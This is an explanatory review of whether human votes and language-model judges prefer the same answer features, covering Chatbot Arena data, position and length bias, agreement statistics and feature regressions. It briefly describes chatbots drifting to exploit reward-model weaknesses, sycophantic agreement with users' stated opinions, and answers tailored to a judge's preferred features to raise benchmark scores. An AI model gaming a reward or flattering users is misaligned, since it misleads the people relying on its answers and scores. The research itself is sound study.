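# Do human and model-generated preferences agree? What comparisons of human votes and language model judgements show

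## Preference pairs, model judges and what agreement means

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and rank them against one another, largely on comparative judgements. A judge reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The judges were originally people, but increasingly they are language models, the same kind of program as the chatbots, which read faster than people and cost far less. Whether this change affects the resulting chatbots depends on whether people and models favour the same qualities in an answer. Researchers have tested this by comparing how much features such as correctness, length, formatting, tone or a refusal to help influence human and model judgements.

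### How votes become data

This work uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. A much-used public source of such pairs is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and then learns which models wrote them. An undecided visitor can keep chatting until a winner emerges, or vote "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

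These voters get no grading scheme, so their votes record what they liked, for whatever reason. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one scale. The voters are also a particular group, which the team expects to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and they read quickly. When graduate students judged a sample of the same pairs again, checking facts with a search engine for three to five minutes per pair, they agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of the pairs and with each other on 79% to 90%. The team attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

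A single preference label reveals very little about the reason behind it. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a pair of answers to a question about who the president of South Africa was. One answer gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious, and any of these differences could have decided the vote.

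### From votes to scores

Ranking chatbots and training them both commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two sides. It gives each side a score s and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

log [ P(A wins) / P(B wins) ] = s(A) − s(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win for A. A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 point higher, and 88% when it is 2 points higher. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

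Chiang and colleagues rank chatbots by giving each one a score, choosing the scores that best fit the votes. Developers training a chatbot score individual answers instead. They build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fitting it to a large set of preference pairs so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. They then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, a chatbot can drift into exploiting the reward model's weaknesses while its answers get no better. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. With either approach, bias in the preference labels carries over to the chatbot.

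### When a model gives the label

Preference labels can come from people (human feedback) or from a model judge (AI feedback). A model judge is a language model that receives the prompt and both answers and is asked to pick the better one, though it can also score one answer at a time. Frick, Li and colleagues write in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that developers optimise most language models against a model judge or a reward model as a substitute for human preference.

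Replacing human voters with a model judge changes the statistical properties of the labels as well as their cost. Arena's labels come from tens of thousands of people, whose quirks partly cancel out. If a single model judge supplies every label in a dataset, its quirks recur throughout.

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model judges, tested for it using pairs of similar answers. GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and several model judges saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent for 24% and favoured the first answer for 75%. The test was hard,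 since even a person would struggle to tell some of the answers apart.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues treat anything else as a tie. Shuffling the order at random requires only one judgement per pair and balances the bias over a large dataset, but it leaves individual labels wrong. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders.

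Newer judges still need the remedy, though some need it much less than others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half. The deviation ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not show that a judge is sound. The direction of the bias also varies. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that three recent judges favoured the second answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61% of the time, although the order was random.

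*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which used pairs with a known correct label, also supports calling an inconsistent verdict a tie. Four judges were right on 60% to 69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, but when it flipped, their original verdict was right on 47% to 51%, no better than chance.

### How much agreement to expect

The simplest way to compare two judges is by their agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer. An early reference point comes from Zheng and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

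The 85% figure covers only the clearer cases. It excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts after the swap, which removed more than a third of the votes on the first round of questions. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% and people agreed with each other on 63%. On the second round, the figures were 66% and 67%. Agreement also depends heavily on which chatbots are compared. It rose from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. The 2023 comparison included some very weak chatbots, so a lower figure on newer data doesn't necessarily mean the judge is worse.

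On the same MT-Bench votes, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges from 2026 agree with people on 79% to 85% of pairs without ties. Agreement has hardly changed in three years, although language models have improved. It is lower on other collections of votes. Wedgwood and colleagues report 68% to 70.5% on about 28,000 pairs, after removing prompts that had a single correct answer. *DSArena* (2026), a November study of data-analysis tasks, reports 66% to 67% for GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro.

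A judge's two-thirds agreement with human labels should be compared with how often a second person agrees with the first on the same pairs. Perfect agreement is impossible when two people give opposite labels to the same pair, because no judge can match both. The comparison also has to be like for like. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge matched the majority of human raters on 72% of pairs of written arguments, while two individual raters agreed on only 56%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is a steadier target than an individual. If each rater departs from the majority independently and equally often, 56% agreement between individuals implies about 67% agreement between an individual and the majority, which removes most of the judge's lead. The study also made a fairer comparison, leaving out one rater at a time and comparing both that rater and the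 judge with the remaining raters. The judge was still at least as close to them as the omitted rater was in 84% of cases.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a similar check to ratings of code summaries, code readability and the notes programmers attach to changes. Overall, the best judges from the original studies all fell below a held-out human. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to beat the human raters at judging content, but a held-out human put in its place showed the same advantage. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters' agreement look poor and an outside rater look good by comparison.

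Chance needs a correction of its own, because two judges who both toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa makes that correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each label. With two equally common labels it is 50%, so an agreement rate of 70% gives a kappa of 0.4. If both judges give one particular label 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where raw agreement is 79–85%, and attribute the drop to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because with three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages leave out human ties, while the kappas evidently count them, so part of the drop must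 come from disagreement about ties.

### Two judges with the same score

Even with a proper human baseline, kappa doesn't show whether a judge's disagreements with people favour one kind of answer, which matters most for AI feedback. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs. Judge R reverses 30 of their choices, 15 towards the longer answer and 15 towards the shorter. Judge L also reverses 30, all towards the longer answer. Both judges have a kappa of 0.4, but Judge L picks the longer answer in 80 pairs and Judge R in 50.

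| | R picks longer | R picks shorter | L picks longer | L picks shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer longer (50) | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| People prefer shorter (50) | 15 | 35 | 30 | 20 |

Each judge agrees with people on 70 pairs. Chance agreement is 50% in both cases, so each has a kappa of 0.4. But R picks the longer answer 50 times, as people do, while L picks it 80 times. Only L differs from people systematically, which means that its disagreements lean the same way whenever a particular feature, here greater length, is present. More labels from R would average out its errors on length, whereas more labels from L would strengthen a reward model's preference for longer answers.

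Some real judges have behaved like L. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer as better in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between extra length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although they used only one judging prompt.

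Wedgwood and colleagues' three model judges agree with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time. If each had reversed 30% of the human labels independently, they would agree with each other only 58% of the time, so they mostly disagree with people on the same pairs. The judges may share a bias, or they may all be choosing what most people would choose over the vote of a single person whose choice was unusual. The agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

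### Weighing the features

Most of the studies that try to separate them use some version of one regression. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model and assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The log-odds of preferring A to B then become a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers:

log-odds of preferring A = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

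Li and colleagues use its simplest form. Each difference is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Fitting means choosing weights that make the observed labels probable. Researchers do this once with people's labels and once with a model judge's labels for the same pairs, then compare the weights. With length as the only feature, the weight is 0 for both people and judge R. For judge L, which picks the longer answer four times as often as the shorter, it is log 4, or about 1.39. Some researchers convert such a weight into a win-rate difference, the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature, usually with length held constant.

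When the regression includes several features, each weight describes the effect of one feature with the others held equal. We could not tell from the South African pair whether accuracy, length or caution decided the vote. We can estimate their separate effects from thousands of pairs, provided that some long answers are wrong and some accurate ones are blunt.

Random error complicates the comparison because it shrinks every weight toward zero. Suppose people prefer the more accurate answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and a judge reverses 30% of their labels at random. The judge then picks the more accurate answer 66 times, and the weight on accuracy falls from 2.20 to 0.66. A model judge whose weights are all closer to zero than people's may therefore just be noisier. A weight that grows or changes sign is much harder to explain by random error.

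The regression also accounts only for measured features. If longer answers tend to contain more examples, and nobody has counted the examples, the weight on length will reflect their appeal too.

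## Chatbot Arena votes and 32 language models compared on 29 properties

Li and colleagues fitted this regression to Chatbot Arena votes and to the verdicts of 32 model judges on the same pairs. Both the chatbots that wrote the answers and the models that judged them date from 2023. The strongest judge was the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo. Later judges would need to be measured separately.

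The votes come from *chatbot_arena_conversations*, a set of 33,000 conversations that LMSYS, the group running Arena, collected from 13,000 IP addresses between April and June 2023. Li and colleagues kept only single-question conversations with a clear winner. They put 400 pairs with unsafe prompts in a separate group and used a classifier to sort the rest into ten scenarios, such as code, advice, creative writing and communication (chitchat and value judgements). They drew 820 pairs from each of the two most common scenarios and 400 from each of the others, for a total of about 5,240 including the unsafe pairs. An average over scenarios therefore gives exam questions far more influence than they have on Arena itself.

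The team gave each model a short prompt asking which response better addressed the user's query, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word. They could not include Claude and Gemini because the providers did not release these probabilities.

### From two answers to 29 numbers

The 29 features fall into three groups. Twenty-one apply to any answer, such as clarity, friendliness, formatting, length and admitting limits ("I cannot access the internet"). Five matter only for certain prompts. For example, an answer can support a stance only if the user expressed one, as in 388 prompts, and can correct a mistake only if the user made one, as in 401. The last three are the absence of minor, moderate and severe errors. A severe error makes the answer totally wrong.

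A program counted the words in each response, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed the other properties, rating both responses from 0 to 3 on most of them. To assess errors, it wrote its own reference answer to the prompt, then listed the mistakes in each response and graded their severity. The team excluded cases that GPT-4-Turbo marked as ones it couldn't check.

Comparing the ratings of two answers gives a score of +1, 0 or −1 for each feature. One Arena visitor asked for a one-day Paris itinerary with no museums and preferably vegan meals, and chose a 102-word answer over a 346-word one. GPT-4-Turbo found one moderate error in the short answer, and one severe, four moderate and one minor error in the long one. The short answer therefore scores +1 on all three error features and −1 on length. The coding ignores the size of a difference, so one moderate error against four counts the same as none against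 one. A difference in length counts only when the shorter answer has less than 70% of the longer one's words.

Li and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each judge in each scenario. With 29 weights and often only 400 pairs, an unrestrained fit would pick up coincidences. They therefore used Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior, a description of which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Their prior was a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.1. It subtracts 10 × |w| from the log-likelihood for each weight w, so a weight moves away from zero only if the votes clearly support it.

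A weight w converts to a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

This is the chance that an answer wins when it is better on that feature and equal on the other 28. A weight of 0.5, for example, gives 62%. A chance below 50% means that the feature makes the judge less likely to choose an answer.

### Errors, admitted limits and agreement with the user

People and GPT-4-Turbo differ most clearly on severe errors. For each kind of error, the table shows the chance that the answer with fewer such errors wins, averaged over the scenarios.

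| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that humans are "less sensitive to errors", but the large gap in the last row is between people and GPT-4-Turbo, not between people and language models in general. For severe errors, people come within three points of the highest figure among the other 31 models.

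People also disliked answers that admitted limits, above all in reply to unsafe prompts and in casual conversation. Li and colleagues report the three most and least favoured features for 16 groups of prompts. Admitting limits is among people's bottom three in 14 groups, but among GPT-4-Turbo's in only four. The team infers that users want an answer to everything they ask, even unsafe requests. Later Arena voters also disfavoured refusals.

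When the prompt contained an opinion, people most favoured answers that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo most favoured answers without severe errors. The team calls this sycophancy, but its measure also counts answers that do what the user asked. In the Paris example, GPT-4-Turbo recorded the wish for vegan food and for a day without museums as two "subjective stances", so an answer that met those requests would count as supporting them. Some of the 388 prompts must contain real opinions, but the result doesn't separate flattery from following requests. The difference on prompts that contained a mistake is easier to interpret. Correcting the user's mistake had the highest weight of all for GPT-4-Turbo but was not in people's top three.

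The two judges agreed on many points. In creative writing, both gave their three highest weights to novelty, freedom from severe errors and meeting the user's constraints. They also had the same top three properties for everyday tasks such as planning and brainstorming.

### Models of similar size have similar tastes

To compare all the judges, Li and colleagues correlated their weights within each scenario and averaged the results. A correlation measures how similar the patterns of weights are, regardless of their overall size. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, and those with more than 30 billion had 0.88. Between the two groups, the average was 0.74. When the models were grouped by family instead, it was 0.81 both within and between families. People and GPT-4-Turbo both correlated less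 strongly with most of the models. Qwen-72B, one of the largest open models in the study, was the closest match to each of them.

Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, changed these patterns little. In nine of ten cases, the raw model's regression weights correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with those of its chatbot versions. The exception, LLaMA-2-7B at 0.52, showed little consistent preference, since the regression predicted only 63% of its choices.

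The strength of the preferences did change. The average gap in log-probability between "A" and "B" was 0.92 for the raw Mistral-7B (odds of about 2.5 to 1) and 5.46 for its chatbot versions (about 235 to 1). This difference does not affect the regression weights, because a preference label records only the winner.

### How much noise could explain

People's weights are smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's on most of the features that GPT-4-Turbo likes, and random error would produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge's real preference between two answers is the weighted sum d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a difference of +1, 0 or −1. The judge picks A if d + s·e is above zero, where e is a random error from the standard logistic distribution and s sets its size. The chance of picking A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)), with the e in this formula being the usual constant, so that:

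log-odds of picking A = (w₁/s)x₁ + (w₂/s)x₂ + …

Increasing s shrinks every weight by the same factor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper on correcting faulty training goals, gives an example in which doubling s lowers a labeller's accuracy on a certain kind of pair from 90% to 75%. Careless clicks have nearly the same effect. If voters press the wrong button in a fraction r of pairs, small weights shrink to 1 − 2r times their original size, and large ones shrink somewhat more.

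Unmeasured tastes also act as noise. Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, simulated a feature with a true weight of 1.00 and left out an unrelated influence on the outcome. The estimated weight fell to 0.84 when the missing influence was as strong as the feature and to 0.61 when it was twice as strong. Mood therefore warns against comparing such weights between groups. Their direction and relative size within one group are safer to interpret.

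The error figures allow a rough test of whether people have GPT-4-Turbo's preferences with added noise. Converted back into weights, the figures for severe errors are about 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo, a ratio of 0.45. For moderate errors they are about 0.10 and 0.32, a ratio of 0.30. If noise alone explained the gap on severe errors, people's weight on moderate errors would be about 0.15, and the better answer would win 53.6% of the time. The observed figure is 52.5%. That one-point difference is too small to be evidence against this explanation, especially since the figures are averages over scenarios with different weights. The prior also distorts the ratios, because its fixed penalty reduces small weights proportionally more than large ones.

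But the noise would have to be very large, with a scale 2.2 times GPT-4-Turbo's or about 25% of voters' choices reversed at random. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists three possible sources of poor votes: users who don't care, users who want to promote a particular model, and arbitrary choices between answers that are hard to tell apart. The graduate students who rechecked Arena votes disagreed with 17% to 27% of them. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations on a similar site and disagreed with 19.6% and 14.0% of the votes. They also disagreed with each other on 16.8%, so not every disagreement with a vote is the voter's mistake. A reversal rate of 25% is at the upper end of what is consistent with these checks.

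The regressions' accuracy also counts against noise in people's votes being the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' regressions predict 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels. If a random quarter of those labels were reversed, the same predictions would match only about 68%, but the regressions fitted to people's votes reach 78.1%. This doesn't rule out the noise explanation, because errors mainly on close pairs would lower accuracy less than random errors.

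The order of the weights is stronger evidence, because multiplying them all by a common factor would not change it. In the code scenario, people's top three features were novelty, rich information and length, while GPT-4-Turbo's were freedom from severe errors, formatting and novelty. If unsafe prompts are counted as an eleventh scenario, freedom from severe errors is in GPT-4-Turbo's top three in all 11 scenarios and in people's top three in eight. Features with similar weights could easily swap places in samples of 400 pairs, but random error is a poor explanation for people's preference for length over correctness in code.

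People who give errors little weight may not notice them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors and missed more of them in assertive answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people gave correct chatbot answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. Overlooking errors would lower the weight on errors but not the weight on length, which fits the reordering. The Arena votes can show that errors reduce support for an answer only slightly, but not that voters would forgive an error if someone pointed it out.

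### GPT-4-Turbo as annotator and judge

GPT-4-Turbo labelled which answers contained errors and was also one of the judges whose sensitivity to errors the study measured. If it marks a true claim as an error, it probably also votes against the answer. If it misses a real error, the error is absent from the annotation and doesn't affect its vote. In both cases, a voter who assesses the claim correctly will seem indifferent to errors.

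Mistakes in GPT-4-Turbo's annotations could make people seem to penalize errors less than GPT-4-Turbo does, even if both penalize them equally. Suppose each prefers the answer it judges to have fewer errors in 90% of pairs. Suppose also that people are always right about which answer has fewer errors, while GPT-4-Turbo is wrong in 15% of pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's votes still match its own annotations 90% of the time, which gives a weight of 2.20. People's votes match those annotations only 78% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15), which gives a weight of 1.27. The ratio of people's weight to GPT-4-Turbo's is 0.58, not far from the 0.45 in the real data.

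To check the annotations, four members of Li's team reviewed 50 pairs. They agreed with 93.1% of GPT-4-Turbo's ratings on general features and 85.1% of the errors it had listed. They agreed with every listed error in 75 of the 100 answers and found no missing errors in 90. However, they were approving or rejecting GPT-4-Turbo's list, which is easier than finding the errors independently and makes agreement more likely. In the Paris example, two restaurants were wrongly described as vegan bakeries, and GPT-4-Turbo graded one error as severe and the other as moderate.

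Mistakes in an annotated variable can bias a later regression even when more than 90% of the annotations are right, according to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), nearly random mistakes mainly shrink the weights, and standard methods can correct for them, but mistakes related to the other variables give a wrong answer however much data there is. Here, the related variable is the annotator's own vote. Models also make different mistakes, according to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), so the choice of annotator could change the weights.

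The results for the other models fit this concern, since GPT-4-Turbo's weight on severe errors was far above any other judge's. They also fit the simpler explanation that GPT-4-Turbo was the most capable judge and recognised more errors. To separate these explanations, someone would need to annotate the errors independently of every judge in the comparison. The circularity matters less for length, which a program counted, and for admitted limits, which are easy to recognise.

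### One "human" made of thousands

Li and colleagues treat each model as a separate judge but pool all the voters into one. Pooling hides differences in taste and shrinks the weights further. If half the voters choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time and the other half 60%, the pool chooses it 75% of the time, for a weight of 1.10, whereas the average of the two groups' weights is 1.30. The effect is worse when tastes are opposed. If half the voters like a feature and the rest dislike it equally strongly, it gets a weight of zero, the same as a feature that nobody notices.

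*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also points out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions to use the site and to vote at all. Li and colleagues narrowed the sample further by dropping ties and "both are bad" votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, and found that 17.1% were "both are bad". If voters used that button when both answers contained serious errors, Li and colleagues' sample excludes some of their strongest reactions to errors.

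Chen and colleagues also found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose even among votes from the same internet address, so voters were becoming harder to please. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Since Li and colleagues used only decisive votes from about three months, rising standards probably had little effect on their weights.

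### Writing for the judge

Li and colleagues also instructed four chatbots to write with either the three features a judge most preferred in that scenario or the three it least preferred, because a regression on existing answers cannot prove that a feature causes a judge to prefer an answer. They scored the new answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. The score is the percentage of wins, so GPT-4-Turbo starts at 50 because its answers are compared with its own.

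| Judge of GPT-4-Turbo's answers | No instruction | Most liked features | Least liked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0 | 81.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0 | 50.8 | 22.1 |
| Two team members, 80 prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, adding the features it most preferred to its own answers raised their score from 13.7 to 42.5. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the same strategy changed the four chatbots' scores by between −0.6 and +2.8 points, perhaps because the answers already had most of the features it preferred. Adding the features it least preferred lowered scores by much more. The two human judges reacted similarly, with gains of at most 3.75 points, or three prompts out of 80, and losses of up to 20. They were members of the research team, so their verdicts are weak evidence about Arena's voters. Li and colleagues conclude that people can manipulate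 benchmarks that use model judges, but their evidence that scores can be raised is strong only for GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge.

In a second version, the team trained two small chatbots, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, on the preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. The labels came from the fitted regressions, which predicted each judge's choice from the 29 features alone. The team removed pairs where the predicted chance of the judge choosing a given response was between 35% and 65%, which left about 4,000 pairs for each judge.

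Training Alpaca-7B towards GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences raised its AlpacaEval score with that judge from 6.5 to 17.3, and training on reversed labels lowered it to 4.1. With GPT-4-Turbo as both target and judge, the score rose from 3.1 to 4.1, and fell to 2.0 with reversed labels. Alpaca-13B's scores moved in the same directions, but the gains were smaller, from 6.2 to 9.2 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 2.5 to 2.9 with GPT-4-Turbo. The 29 properties therefore capture enough of a judge's preferences to guide a chatbot's training. However, both Alpaca models were weak, and any judge would probably have scored clearer, more informative answers higher. Scoring each trained chatbot with a judge other than its target would help to separate general improvement from adaptation to one judge's preferences.

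## Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 Turbo labelling the same answers

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo with anonymous Arena voters, using feature annotations that GPT-4-Turbo had produced itself. The MultiPref dataset avoids both the anonymous voters and the model's own annotations. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, written by six chatbots in reply to 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each pair. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Both groups could prefer one answer slightly or clearly, or call a tie, and about 26% of their labels are ties. The April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo then labelled the same pairs.

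Labels from separate datasets depend on the answers being compared as well as on the judges. The two answers differ in their use of bold and italic text in 31% of MultiPref pairs, but in only 2% of pairs in PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics. PRISM's annotators therefore had few chances to show a preference for such formatting. In MultiPref, the experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 Turbo all compared the same answers, so differences between their labels must come from the judges or from how they were asked.

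### Measuring what the labels reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured 40 features, from emojis to refusals. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which answer in a pair showed the feature more, or that the feature did not apply. Gemini was not one of the judges under comparison, which reduces the circularity in Li and colleagues' study, although it may share some of GPT-4-Turbo's tastes. The team then compared Gemini's marks with each set of preference labels:

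strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the feature more. Kappa measures how well the preference labels match Gemini's marks on those pairs. The team set chance agreement at 50% because Gemini saw the answers in random order, so kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. Ties aside, strength is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer shows the feature more, minus the share in which the rejected answer does.

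A feature can have a low strength because it is rare, even if people care about it. When Gemini marked one answer as more factually correct, people preferred that answer about three quarters of the time. They preferred the more verbose answer about two thirds of the time. But correctness differed in only 14% of pairs, while verbosity differed in 96%, so correctness has a strength of 0.07 and verbosity has a strength of 0.34.

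Correctness is also harder to annotate. Two members of the team marked ten features in 101 Arena pairs without seeing Gemini's choices. When they and Gemini both marked a feature as applicable, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting, but only 64% for correctness. The estimated strength of correctness is therefore probably too low.

The team compiled the 40 features by hand and could have missed something important. Their software can also propose features, using a method from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A constitution here is a short list of written principles that tells a model judge how to choose between answers. The method works backwards from the labels, looking for the list of at most n principles that lets a model judge reproduce as many of them as possible:

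1. A language model reads each labelled pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how many labels it gets right and wrong.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by right minus wrong answers.

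In one test, the researchers reversed a set of human labels. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% when it followed a constitution derived from 65 other pairs. The constitution's principles therefore contained information about the labels, but they may not be the annotators' reasons, because a different list might reproduce the labels equally well.

The method revealed less on MultiPref, where Findeis and colleagues ran it on 1,000 pairs with GPT-4o mini as the model. It kept three principles from the experts' labels, favouring detailed explanations, examples and practical tips. It kept five from the non-experts' labels, of which three concerned detail and the others favoured a structured breakdown and varied vocabulary. The model judge reproduced the labels no better with either list than without one, so the comparison of experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo relies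 on the hand-made list.

### Shared directions, different strengths

Each group of people gave two labels per pair, which the team split into two full sets. The table shows the strengths for both sets.

| Feature of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
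| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the judges' preferences on these features go in the same direction. They generally get stronger from experts to non-experts to GPT-4-Turbo, but the differences in actual choices are modest. Experts chose the more verbose answer in about 66% of pairs, non-experts in 69% and GPT-4-Turbo in 70%.

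These five features had the largest gaps of all 40, so the gap on any other feature is at most about 0.06. A gap that size could still matter for a rare feature. Correctness has an overall strength of only 0.07, so it could matter much more to one group than to another and still not appear in the table.

### Simpler rules or noisier people

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler rules than people do, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. The measured features would then account for more of GPT-4-Turbo's choices than of non-experts' choices, and for the least of experts' choices. Random error could produce the same ranking if experts' choices were the noisiest and GPT-4-Turbo's the least noisy.

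The strengths can be used to test the noise explanation. Randomly reversing a fraction r of a judge's labels multiplies every strength by 1 − 2r, so if two judges differed only in noise, the ratio of their strengths would be the same for every feature. The next table gives these ratios, using the average of each group's two sets.

| Feature | Experts ÷ non-experts | Non-experts ÷ GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
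| More verbose | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| More concise | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| More structured formatting | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More bold and italics | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| More formal language | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The experts' lower strengths seem more likely to come from considerations that have little to do with these five features, such as whether a technical argument holds up, than from random labelling errors. This is close to the team's own explanation. Either cause would lower all five strengths. The ratios of experts' to non-experts' strengths are fairly similar, as they would be if the difference were due to random errors, and reversing about 7% of the non-experts' labels at random would give roughly the experts' strengths. But the experts would then have to be the more careless group, whereas the survey *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports that crowdsourced labels tend to be noisier and that experts with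 similar backgrounds may agree closely.

Noise alone does not explain the gap between non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. A reversal rate of about 1% would account for the difference on verbosity, but the difference on formal language would require 13%. If the ratio for verbosity also applied to formal language, the non-experts' strength would be about 0.165. The measured values are 0.12 and 0.13, with 95% confidence intervals reaching only 0.13 and 0.14. GPT-4-Turbo favours length about as much as the non-experts do, but favours formal language and bold text more. A somewhat different taste fits this pattern better than simpler rules, which could explain higher strengths in general but not why length is the exception.

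This test has limits. The table contains the five largest gaps, which favours unusual ratios, and real errors fall mostly on close pairs rather than at random. The result for formality also depends on how Gemini 2.5 Flash judges formality. When the team compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Gemini 2.5 Pro answers as more formal overall (a strength of 0.17), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as less formal (−0.26). If Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to label answers as formal when they have qualities that GPT-4-Turbo prefers, GPT-4-Turbo's preference for formality will look stronger than it is.

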